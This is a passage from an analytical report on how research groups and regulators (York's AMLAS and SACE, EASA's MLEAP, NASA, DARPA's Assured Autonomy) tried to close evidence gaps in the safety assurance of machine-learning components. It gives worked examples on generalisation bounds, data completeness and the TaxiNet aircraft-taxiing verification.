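The proof still leaves a lot uncovered. Like other proofs of local robustness, it applies only to the images the engineers already have. The robustness requirement describes fog as none, low, medium or high, and somebody has to decide what "high" means on DeepCert's scale. The stop-sign component must also find signs and draw boxes around them, which is harder than labelling an image. Paterson and colleagues would use another method to prove that small changes in the input do not make the detector miss a sign.

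Their fog plot is an illustration, and its limit of 0.5 was not measured on a real detector. The plot shows what a developer would do with such a result, but not that DeepCert can produce one for a full-size object detector. The worked example therefore gives no reason to put DeepCert above step 1 on the usability scale for this claim. The example only suggests DeepCert to developers, whereas step 3 requires formal acceptance.

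### Adaptation in operation

The adaptation barrier had much less effect on the guidance. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.6 Handling change during operation* lists changes in behaviour "as a result of learning" as an example of what developers need to handle. Gadd, of the University of Oxford, wrote automotive guidance for the entry, which covers changes in weather, lighting, surrounding objects and road users, and the vehicle's internal settings, and proposes sensing that such changes disrupt less. Such sensing could help a car with a fixed network drive through snow, but the guidance doesn't address a network whose weights change after a regulator has approved it.

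The programme published guidance on monitoring a system in operation, but a monitor is of limited use unless the system has a safe way to respond to an alarm. The University of York's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* covers that response. York notes that handing control to a human operator may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others, but the guidance on how to choose is still marked "To be determined".

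AMLAS mostly avoids the problem by focusing on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before deploying it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the guidance, particularly on requirements and data, may help with other types of learning. This restriction made sense for a first version, because offline learning was the main way people used ML in autonomous systems. But it meant that the programme's main guidance on ML left out the hardest part of one of the barriers the programme had listed.

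The closest thing to relevant evidence was probably TIGARS's work on regression faults, where a retrained network lost abilities it previously had. A car that learned in service could lose abilities in the same way, and its safety case would have to show that it had not lost any that mattered.

### The barriers seven years later

York followed AMLAS with guidance for whole systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages for developers, from describing where a system will operate to verifying that it is safe there. SACE first appeared in July 2022, and version 1.1 followed in July 2026, with changes mainly to the verification stage. SACE covers the system and its subsystems and leaves ML components to AMLAS.

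Their scope shows what became of several barriers from the 2018 list.

| Barrier | Treatment in AMLAS or SACE |
|---|---|
| Training and testing AI | AMLAS gives a structure for the argument and leaves the amount of data to the developer |
| Verification | AMLAS gives a structure for tests and proofs, but the proofs do not yet work for many industrial networks |
| Bounding behaviour: recognising the limits of safe operation and leaving them safely | SACE has a stage for this |
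| Adaptation | AMLAS focuses on offline learning; SACE excludes safety activities carried out after deployment |
| Risk acceptance | SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists |
| Systems of systems | SACE does not explicitly cover the added risks of several autonomous systems working together |

Of the barriers on the list, SACE addresses bounding behaviour most directly. Developers must assess what happens outside the intended operating conditions, show that the system recognises the boundary, assure the transitions across it, and plan how to minimise risk on the other side. The guidance appeared four years after the list, and it still leaves developers to find the evidence. For example, a car can follow its plan for thick fog only if it can tell that the fog has become too thick, and the developer has to find evidence that its sensors can do so.

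York made more progress on how to organise a safety argument than on what would settle it. According to the SACE document, defining "sufficiently safe" needs extensive, continuing research because it depends on ethics, law and how people perceive risk. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues also listed how to define precise safety metrics for ML components as an open question. Their question concerned a model's scores, while the 2018 barrier concerned society's tolerance of risk, but both require someone to decide what level of performance to accept.

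The original guidance does not cover some newer systems. Paterson and colleagues focus mainly on conventional networks, such as image classifiers, and do not address generative AI. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument patterns for driving models that take written instructions as well as camera images, and finds earlier approaches harder to apply to them. Developers can test the narrow job of a network that only detects stop signs, but a model that follows instructions also needs a safety case for how it interprets them, including ones its developers did not anticipate.

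### Who has used the results

The University of York counts 169 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. This output suggests a productive research group, given funding of £12 million over six years. It gives little indication of how many evidence gaps the group closed, because a paper counts whether it closes a gap or only describes one. Downloads of the guidance would be a similarly weak measure, since they would include engineers who read AMLAS and rejected it.

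Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* presents the review of the demonstrator projects as highlighting their impact. The centre that wrote the review is a partnership between the foundation and the university, so the organisations that paid for and ran the projects were also judging them. The review is still a reasonable source for what the teams did. The foundation's support for the £10 million successor shows that the funder was satisfied, but not whether the work would satisfy the people who rely on a safety case.

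Use by outsiders is more informative because it can show whether people who did not write a method can follow it, and which parts they struggle to complete. Borg and colleagues produced a safety case for SMIRK, an ML-based emergency braking system for pedestrians, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* includes SMIRK among the driving systems in earlier assurance work. No approval depended on the SMIRK safety case, so it cannot show that the resulting evidence would satisfy a regulator.

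Paterson and colleagues report that developers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and that it has supported policy and industry guidance in defence, healthcare and the automotive sector. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data* reports that a draft British standard for validating AI in healthcare, BS 30440, refers to AMLAS. A reference in a standard carries more weight than a paper count, because a committee had to agree to include it. But AMLAS is a method for building an argument, and referring to it does not amount to accepting a particular proof or test result as adequate support for a claim. The reference would therefore not move DeepCert, for example, any closer to step 3.

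## How EASA turned guidance objectives into a research contract

EASA certifies aircraft designs in the European Union, so missing evidence has more immediate consequences under its guidance than under York's. An applicant who cannot show that an ML component meets EASA's objectives may not get the product approved. In 2022, EASA hired three organisations to research ways of meeting those objectives.

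| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | EASA publishes its AI Roadmap |
| March 2020 | EASA and the company Daedalean publish their first study of neural networks |
| April 2021 | EASA releases a draft concept paper for consultation |
| May 2021 | EASA and Daedalean finish their second study |
| December 2021 | EASA publishes Issue 01 of the concept paper |
| May 2022 | The research contract, known as MLEAP, begins |
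| May 2023 | The contractors publish an interim report |
| March 2024 | EASA publishes Issue 02 of the concept paper |
| May 2024 | MLEAP ends and the contractors complete their final report |

### From the roadmap to the first objectives

The roadmap set out four "building blocks" for trustworthy AI: learning assurance, an initial analysis of the application, explanations of the system's results, and measures to reduce any remaining risk. EASA planned to start with systems that assist a human (Level 1), then cover systems that team up with a human (Level 2), and finally systems that act with much less supervision (Level 3).

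EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops ML-based flight control software, worked out much of what learning assurance should involve in two joint studies titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) carries the partners' announcement of the results. The first study used Daedalean's visual landing guidance as its example and outlined a development process for ML. The second, which took ten months and used a system that spots other aircraft, covered the steps for putting a trained network into an aircraft, explainability, and the safety assessment of the whole system.

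The influence ran mainly from these studies to the guidance. EASA used findings from both when it drafted the concept paper it released in April 2021. The first study came out only a month after the roadmap, and its full report ran to 140 pages, so most of the work must have been under way before the roadmap appeared. Daedalean had a commercial reason to take part, since it wanted to sell ML-based avionics and needed to know how to get them certified.

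The announcement describes the studies as "opening the door" to certification of the first Level 1 applications. This was optimistic, because nearly three years later EASA still had no way for applicants to meet some of its most important objectives.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They work down one side of the V from the aircraft's requirements to the details of each part, build the parts, and then work up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA turned the V into a W because developers have to verify an ML component twice, once as a trained model and again after converting it into a form that runs on the aircraft.

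In Issue 02, EASA sets objectives for every stage. For a camera system that finds the runway during a landing, the stages would look roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers take the requirements that the system's designers have assigned to the ML component and define its operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges. These might include the weather, the brightness of the image and the amount of blur from vibration. Engineers also write requirements for the data.
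2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and prepares images, then divides them into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related applications, the test set must have no data points in common with the other two.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team chooses the type of model and the learning algorithm, and decides what results would be acceptable. It must also provide a limit on how much worse the model may do on new images.
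4. **Training.** The team fits the model to the training set and uses the validation set to compare versions.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team uses the test set to measure performance and check the limit from the third stage. It also checks that the model tolerates ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and copes with adverse conditions, such as snow. If the results send the team back to an earlier stage, it may need a new test set.
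6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the trained model so that it can run on the aircraft's hardware. They may have to simplify it, which can change its behaviour.
7. **Verification of the converted model.** Engineers repeat the tests and integrate the model into the wider system.
8. **Final checks.** The team confirms that it used the right data sets and achieved the guarantees it had promised, then verifies the component's original requirements.

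The stages in EASA's guidance are similar to those of AMLAS, but developers work through numbered objectives and propose a means of compliance for each, instead of filling in argument patterns.

### Objectives with no agreed means of compliance

EASA suggests ways to meet many of its objectives under the heading "anticipated means of compliance", but some of these suggestions are incomplete. For example, under Objective LM-04, "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. EASA reviews the theory behind these bounds and concludes that, for large models such as neural networks, they are often too loose to help unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It then states that further detail is "expected to benefit from the MLEAP project deliverables".

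EASA attaches the same note to the objectives on robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) and on checking the bound with test data (LM-14). It also expected MLEAP to provide more ways to show that data sets are complete and representative. These passages describe gaps specifically enough for researchers to attempt a solution and fail, which makes them much more useful than York's 2018 barriers.

The gaps also restrict what companies can sell. In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially reject ML components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, because experience was limited and some means of compliance did not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, where the training data has no labels, EASA would accept only Level D components, partly because it considered generalisation bounds difficult to produce.

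### A bound that gives no useful guarantee

Suppose the runway detector makes errors on a fraction *E*<sub>in</sub> of its training images and would make errors on a fraction *E*<sub>out</sub> of all the images it could meet in service. The generalisation gap, *G*, is the difference between the two. Nobody can measure *E*<sub>out</sub> directly, so a bound gives a probability that the gap is small:

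P(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the training data was so unrepresentative that the limit fails. EASA gives an example from a line of theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971:

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

The number of training examples is *n*. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that this type of model can fit, however they are labelled. A very flexible model can memorise its training data, so good results on that data give little reason to expect good results on new data.

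For a simple model with a VC dimension of 10, a million training images and *δ* set at 0.05, the formula limits the gap to about 1.1 percentage points. So if the model is wrong on 2% of its training images, the developer can be fairly confident that it will be wrong on no more than about 3.1% of new ones.

Image networks often have millions of weights, and their VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights. If *d* is also a million, the same calculation gives a limit of 83 percentage points, so the developer can promise only that the network will be wrong less than 85% of the time. Tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a runway in the image. The network may be excellent, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Bringing the limit down to 1 percentage point would take about 124 billion training images.

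EASA notes that developers with a large separate test set can get bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, implies that with 10,000 independent test images the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. Such a bound is far more useful for a deep network than one that depends on complexity, but it does not help much with rare failures. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000, developers would need about 300,000 test images with no errors.

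Both approaches assume that the images are independent of one another and that conditions in service match those in the data. If developers collected images only in summer and the aircraft later flew to snowy airports, the second assumption would fail and neither calculation would apply.

### What EASA paid for

According to EASA's fact sheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, the MLEAP contract ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400 from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. The lead contractor was Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus. Its partners were LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis, an 18-person company that sells software for checking the reliability of AI systems.

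In its call for tender, EASA wanted the research to make approval easier by "identifying concrete means of compliance with the learning assurance objectives", as quoted in the contractors' final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024). The contractors then agreed with EASA which objectives each technical task would address.

| Task | Lead | Main question | Objectives include |
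|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LNE | Is the data complete and representative? | DA-03, DA-04, DM-07 |
| 2 | Airbus Protect | Will the model do as well on new data? | LM-04, LM-07, LM-09, LM-14 |
| 3 | Numalis | Is the model stable and robust? | LM-02, LM-11, LM-12, LM-13 |

The link between the gaps in evidence and the research is unusually well documented here. The tender repeats the language of the guidance, and the tasks correspond to numbered objectives. The same people also worked on both the guidance and the research. EASA lists Guillaume Soudain as the author of Issue 02 and, on its project page, as its lead for robustness. It lists François Triboulet as the reviewer of Issue 02 and, on the same project page, as its lead for data.

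The contract started about 13 months after the draft concept paper made these objectives public. EASA had known about the problem with generalisation bounds since at least March 2020, when the first CoDANN study described it. The tender has a 2021 reference number, so procurement probably caused part of the delay.

The budget was small for the scale of the problem. If EASA had divided it equally among the three technical tasks and spent nothing on management or public events, each task would have received less than €490,000. That could pay a small team for two years to compare existing methods, but the team would have been unlikely to develop a new theory of generalisation.

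### The three use cases

The team tried its methods on three aviation tasks, using models and data from Airbus projects and open sources.

The first task was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions to pilots. The recordings covered several accents, including French and Chinese. The target was a word error rate of 10%. If errors fell on words independently, a system that just met this target would transcribe a ten-word instruction perfectly only about 35% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the pilot uses the transcript for and which words are wrong, since an error in an altitude matters much more than one in a greeting.

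Another system inspected photographs of aircraft for damage such as dents and lightning strikes, with a target of 95% accuracy. The team questioned what this figure meant and how the errors were distributed. As with the 95% requirement for York's stop-sign detector, the system could meet its target and still fail completely on one kind of case, such as lightning strikes on a particular material.

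The third was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, whose networks other researchers had first verified in 2017. It relies on large lookup tables that give the right manoeuvre for each situation, and the aim was to train a network that reproduced the tables completely. This case is easier to assure than the other two because the tables already specify the correct behaviour. Engineers can compare the network with every entry, but they can't test a network on every possible photograph of a dent.

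### Complete and representative data

LNE's team drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether data is complete and representative. These included the number of dimensions in the data, the performance the system needs and how people label examples. The team tested methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation tasks.

No method or tool the team tested could isolate even a subset of these factors. Ideally, a tool would measure each one separately. The methods gave hints that experts had to interpret. They worked to some extent on tables and images but did not help with numerical representations of speech. The final report describes classification systems as reasonably well covered and transcription systems as much less well covered.

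Measuring how much data is missing requires knowing what a complete data set would contain. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into cells and counting the examples in each. This can work for a few parameters, such as altitude and airspeed. But ten parameters split into ten intervals each produce 10 billion cells, and almost all of them will be empty in any data set a company could collect.

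Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. If one landing in a hundred is in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 foggy ones, which may be too few for the network to learn from. Adding thousands more would help training, but the set would no longer reflect how often fog occurs. The team concluded that developers have to justify this trade-off by referring to the operational design domain.

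EASA included some of this work in its guidance before the project ended. In Issue 02, it credits MLEAP's interim report with several methods, including principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into two or three so that the data can be plotted and checked for empty regions. An empty region may indicate missing examples, but the plot does not show which kind of weather or runway is missing. EASA also adopted the project's less encouraging finding that applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and much expert judgement.

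### Generalisation and robustness

Airbus Protect's team updated a table of generalisation bounds from the first CoDANN study and tried a selection of bounds, first on small models and then on the aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise enough to support the claim that test-set performance would persist for moderately sized networks, but they were inconclusive for deep ones. EASA's own review of the theory gave reason to expect this, but applicants now had evidence from aviation systems.

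The team also warned against some measures that predict generalisation from the size of a network's weights. Some of these correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could pick the worse network. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to correct for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation. The final report recommends supplementing bounds with simulation, error analysis and statistical tests. This is sensible, but it leaves applicants with no single number that satisfies LM-04.

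Numalis's team compared statistical, formal and empirical ways of checking robustness and stability. Statistical tests work on large models but sample only some of the possible inputs. Formal methods can mostly prove only local robustness. The main exceptions are models with few enough inputs for a proof to cover the whole input range. An ACAS Xu network, for example, receives only a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Empirical methods, such as field trials, show how the complete system behaves but give less confidence about untested cases.

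The team recommended combining these approaches. It also found that most formal verification tools were still academic, with a few industrial products starting to appear. Numalis sells one of those products and edits international standards on the robustness of neural networks, so it had an interest in a favourable assessment of formal methods. That makes its finding that the proofs are mostly local more credible.

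### How far the guidance directed MLEAP

EASA's guidance determined the questions that MLEAP addressed. Without the objectives, there would have been no reason to group data, generalisation and robustness together or to test these methods on aviation tasks under one contract. The guidance had much less influence on the methods. The bounds came from decades of learning theory, and Numalis had already developed its verification tool. MLEAP's new contributions were mainly the comparisons, the results on aviation tasks and a six-step development process that puts the W into practice.

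On the usability scale, bounds for moderately sized networks and local robustness proofs reached step 2 because the team applied them to realistic aviation tasks. Bounds for deep networks did not reach it because the attempt was inconclusive. The data methods in Issue 02 came close to step 3, but EASA says the document is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and it describes the means of compliance as anticipated. An applicant who uses one of these methods still has to persuade EASA that the result is adequate.

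The schedule also limited what the project could contribute to Issue 02, which came out two months before the final report and so could draw only on earlier results. The complete findings could be used only in later documents, such as the formal rule proposal NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 03. EASA had expected MLEAP's results to let it relax some of the limits on ML in safety-critical systems, but the final results gave it little reason to do so for deep networks at Levels A and B.

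EASA and Collins Aerospace also published a separate joint study of formal methods in April 2023. According to EASA, it identified these methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives from the concept paper, and the MLEAP team used and extended its findings. The study's questions also appear to have come from the guidance, though the methods were again older.

### NASA's two responses

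NASA first responded to the guidance by comparing EASA's objectives with its own existing research. In May 2021, a month after the draft came out, Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* listed NASA tools and projects that might help with each objective. Brat worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, where researchers already had tools for writing precise requirements, analysing neural networks and monitoring systems in operation.

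NASA listed relevant work for nine of the twelve objectives on managing and verifying the learning process, but for only three of the ten on data management. The gaps suggest that NASA's researchers had concentrated on analysing models after training and had done less on how developers should collect and label data. The entries show that relevant work existed, but not that the draft prompted it.

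Brat also criticised EASA's suggested means of compliance for LM-04 for assuming that training, test and operational data came from the same distribution. That assumption may be reasonable for predicting flight paths from similar telemetry, but is much less so for finding debris on a runway. NASA researchers had instead made test sets that differed increasingly from the training data, to see how far conditions could change before performance fell too much. This provides no mathematical guarantee, but it addresses changes in the data distribution, which a tighter bound based on the same assumption would not.

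They had also found that randomly dividing video frames between training and test sets gave misleadingly good results, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames make up less than six minutes of video and are far from equivalent to 10,000 independent images. To avoid this problem, they assigned whole blocks of video to each set and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

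A few of Brat's entries describe work still needed, such as defining what counts as a failure in an ML component and how to represent faults in one. Brat also planned to spend the summer studying coverage, which is how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests exercises. NASA had already done early work on coverage, so the guidance may have raised the topic's priority rather than introduced it.

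Three years later, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, set out the evidence that an applicant would need at a minimum. They wrote the report to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry. It concentrates on networks that developers train on labelled data and do not change in service. For the runway detector, their six categories would include evidence like this:

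| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating context | A complete description of the weather, lighting and runways the detector must handle |
| Requirements | An analysis showing that the requirements are consistent and that some design could meet them all |
| Data | Checks that the labels are right and that the images cover the described conditions |
| Performance | Results that relate to the aircraft's safety requirements, both before and after conversion |
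| Architecture | A monitor that stops unsuitable images from reaching the network |
| Verification | Tests of extreme cases and proofs of particular properties |

Agogino and colleagues cite EASA's guidance and the first CoDANN study, but policy work at the Federal Aviation Administration inspired their categories, and the content comes mainly from their own research. Their appendix describes five groups of tools, four of which include tools from Brat's 2021 list. EASA's guidance seems to have helped NASA organise and present its research, but there is little sign that it changed the direction of most of that research.

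The report does answer one of Brat's questions from 2021. It defines failure on an input as an error larger than the model's requirements allow. This works if someone can set the limit, but Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that common performance measures are hard to relate to safety objectives. They also describe traceability as a known gap for complex data such as images, although engineers can easily link simple measurements such as air temperature to parameters in the operational design domain.

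Agogino and colleagues do not specify how much evidence would be enough for a component at a given level of criticality, and leave that question for a future revision. An applicant could therefore submit evidence in all six categories and still not know whether a regulator would accept it.

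## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program set out to show and what it produced

DARPA began Assured Autonomy in 2017 to address systems that keep learning after deployment, a harder case than NASA's fixed networks. DARPA argued that existing assurance methods assume that a deployed system "does not learn and evolve". Tests of a conventional brake controller remain valid because its program stays the same. If a learning controller changes its own weights after testing, the test results apply only to the earlier version.

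The Pentagon had concluded in a May 2015 testing strategy that nobody could test every state and input of an autonomous system, and that existing methods were insufficient by themselves. DARPA quoted this conclusion in its briefing for bidders, along with an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that traditional testing could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation was cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

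The 2015 text is nearly as broad as York's barriers, so it gave researchers little to work on. DARPA defined the gap more specifically with its idea of continual assurance, in which some evidence is "conditional". For example, tests on clear daytime images support a claim about an aircraft's camera system only while the camera is capturing such images, so a monitor has to check that condition during operation.

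### Organisation, targets and money

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and gave bidders illustrative targets for each.

| Technical area | Starting point | Phase 1 target | Phase 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design for assurance:** tools for designing, testing and proving properties of systems that learn | Systems with 10 or more variables and no learned components | 20 variables, 1–2 simple learned components | 100 variables, 4–6 complex learned components |
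| **Monitoring and control:** safer learning, and monitors that enforce limits | None | Monitors add 50% to the computing load | 10% |
| **Dynamic assurance:** safety cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation | None | 10 pieces of conditional evidence | 1,000 pieces |
| **Platforms:** vehicles and test problems for the other teams | 10,000–100,000 physical trials | A tenth as many | A thousandth as many |

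Most of these targets measure how large a problem the tools can handle. A safety case with 1,000 pieces of weak evidence would meet the third target. The fourth is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it depends on someone agreeing that a few dozen trials plus the new evidence are worth as much as tens of thousands of trials. The targets were illustrative, and DARPA asked bidders to propose their own measures. Its announcement of the Phase 1 results gives no results for the illustrative targets.

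DARPA planned Assured Autonomy as an 18-month phase followed by two 15-month phases, running from May 2018 to April 2022, but still described the program as ongoing in June 2022. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) allots it $14.7 million for fiscal year 2018 and $18.02 million for 2019. The 2019 figure alone exceeds York's six-year budget and is roughly ten times what EASA spent on MLEAP. The same document describes Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of DARPA's explainable AI program, so the published gap was probably not the only reason for starting it.

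DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three groups of teams at the end of Phase 1. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft that taxis itself. HRL Laboratories worked with a US Army research centre on an off-road vehicle and used computer-checked proofs for a system that separates the ground from obstacles in lidar data. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seabed without a map.

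### TaxiNet

The aircraft problem, TaxiNet, has the richest public record. A camera on the right wing looks forward along the runway, and a neural network estimates two numbers from each image. Cross-track error, *p*, is the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline in metres, and heading error, *θ*, is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller then sets the steering angle, *φ*. Several studies use this formula:

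*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

If the aircraft is 2 metres to one side of the line and pointing straight down the runway, the controller steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the line, the controller makes no correction and the aircraft stays 2 metres off.

TaxiNet is easier to specify than a stop-sign detector because engineers can state where the aircraft must be. Defining every image the camera might take is still the hard part, as it was with stop signs.

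Different teams also used very different networks. The network SGT studied had around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and took colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, and used a network with only 32 units in its hidden layers, partly so that a proof tool could check it faster. They then searched for and found sequences of image noise that would steer the aircraft off the runway. Although both networks do the same job, a proof about the small one is no evidence about the large one.

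In both versions, engineers trained the network beforehand and then kept its weights fixed. The TaxiNet studies therefore tested whether a network could handle changing surroundings, but did not address networks that keep learning during use, which was the gap DARPA had emphasised in 2017.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit to look for conditions that would break this requirement, a process known as falsification. Boeing did not initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known weak spots. The published figures come from a second round of experiments, on a copy of TaxiNet that the researchers trained themselves.

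Each test was a 30-second run in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. VerifAI varied the time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because some runs began up to 8 metres from the centreline, the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and required it to stay there for the rest of the run.

The original network met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When Fremont and colleagues looked for the causes, they found that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings.

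A less obvious problem appeared on clear afternoons, when performance varied erratically despite good light. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at those times. When they reran the tests with the simulator's shadows switched off, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft passed every time, which showed that the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

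This is useful evidence for a safety case because each failure has a physical cause that an engineer can recognise. A list of altered pixels would be much harder to act on. Fixing the failures was more difficult. The researchers retrained the network several times, with the same number of images as before.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
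| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all the conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better than the others at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse along the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the researchers kept the random sample, added 20% more images, all from the intersection, and trained further. The pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. TIGARS had found a similar problem, in which retraining made a network lose abilities it already had.

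The 86% figure probably understates how often TaxiNet would taxi safely in normal service, because the tests included awkward starting angles and bad weather much more often than they occur at an airport. Fremont and colleagues accept that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and note that Boeing never meant to deploy this prototype.

VerifAI reached step 2 on the usability scale as a way of finding failures, because it worked on a realistic prototype from industry. DARPA's program paid for part of the work, alongside the National Science Foundation, Toyota and others. Members of the Berkeley team had published an agenda for verified AI in 2016, so the program did not set their direction, but it gave them an industrial problem and led them to extend their tools, for instance by connecting VerifAI to X-Plane.

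### A proof over generated images

Simulation can miss a failure that lies between two tests. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, instead tried to prove that the small version of TaxiNet would keep the aircraft on the runway. They got around the problem of defining every runway image by training a second network to draw them. The proof works as follows:

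1. The drawing network, or generator, receives the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers, and produces a matching 8-by-16 image. The extra numbers account for differences such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
2. The researchers connect the generator to the control network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, which is few enough for existing proof methods.
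3. They divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a proof tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
4. From those angles and the equations for the aircraft's motion, they work out every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat the calculation.

Because the method rounds outwards at each step, it can fail to clear a safe starting point, but it will not clear an unsafe one if the assumptions hold. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, will stay on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it settles into a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards, which probably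 have too little time to turn.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. Many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found occurred in those conditions. The generator also produced flawed images at the extremes of its two extra inputs, so the researchers excluded them from the proof.

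To check how much the generator might be missing, the researchers measured the distance in pixel values from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This worked well for comparing generators, and it showed that one had missed large parts of the dashed centreline. It is weaker support for a safety claim, because the comparison used the same simulated images that trained the generator, and the TIGARS team had already objected that mathematical distance is a poor guide to whether two images look different.

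*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the earlier proof feasible, including shrinking the images and replacing the original generator with a simpler one. Because of these simplifications, the proof is at step 1 for the claim that a camera-based system will keep a real aircraft on a runway.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation, not DARPA, although Stanford was also on Collins's DARPA team. Others have used the task since. *VeriX* (2022) trained a network on taxiing images and used verification to find which pixels the network's estimates depended on, mainly those around the centreline. TaxiNet thus gave researchers outside the program a test case, but their proof methods came from elsewhere, including earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance.

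*SAVER* (2024) took a statistical approach. It added random noise to the small images and tested whether a simulated aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees could get within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability. The aircraft could not, but this does not contradict the earlier proof, which did not cover this kind of noise.

The number of simulated runs in such a test follows from a standard inequality:

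*n* ≥ ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probabilities, and *β* is the chance that the error exceeds *ε*. With *ε* at 0.1 and *β* at 0.001, 381 runs are enough. Like the test-set bounds in EASA's guidance, this method works for networks of any size but helps little with rare failures. Cutting the error margin from 10 percentage points to 0.1 percentage points would take about 3.8 million runs.

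### Monitors and a dynamic assurance case

Other teams accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong and tried to catch its mistakes. Collins Aerospace, with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, put a simulated defect into the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system and demonstrated monitors that intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The teams also tried monitors on a small test aircraft. According to DARPA, the monitors detected an obstacle during taxiing and the aircraft steered around it. When noise or an obstruction interfered with the camera's view, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. These live tests bring the monitors to step 2. DARPA also described the technologies as "provably enhancing system safety", but that claim is harder to assess because its announcement does not give the number of runs, missed obstacles or false alarms.

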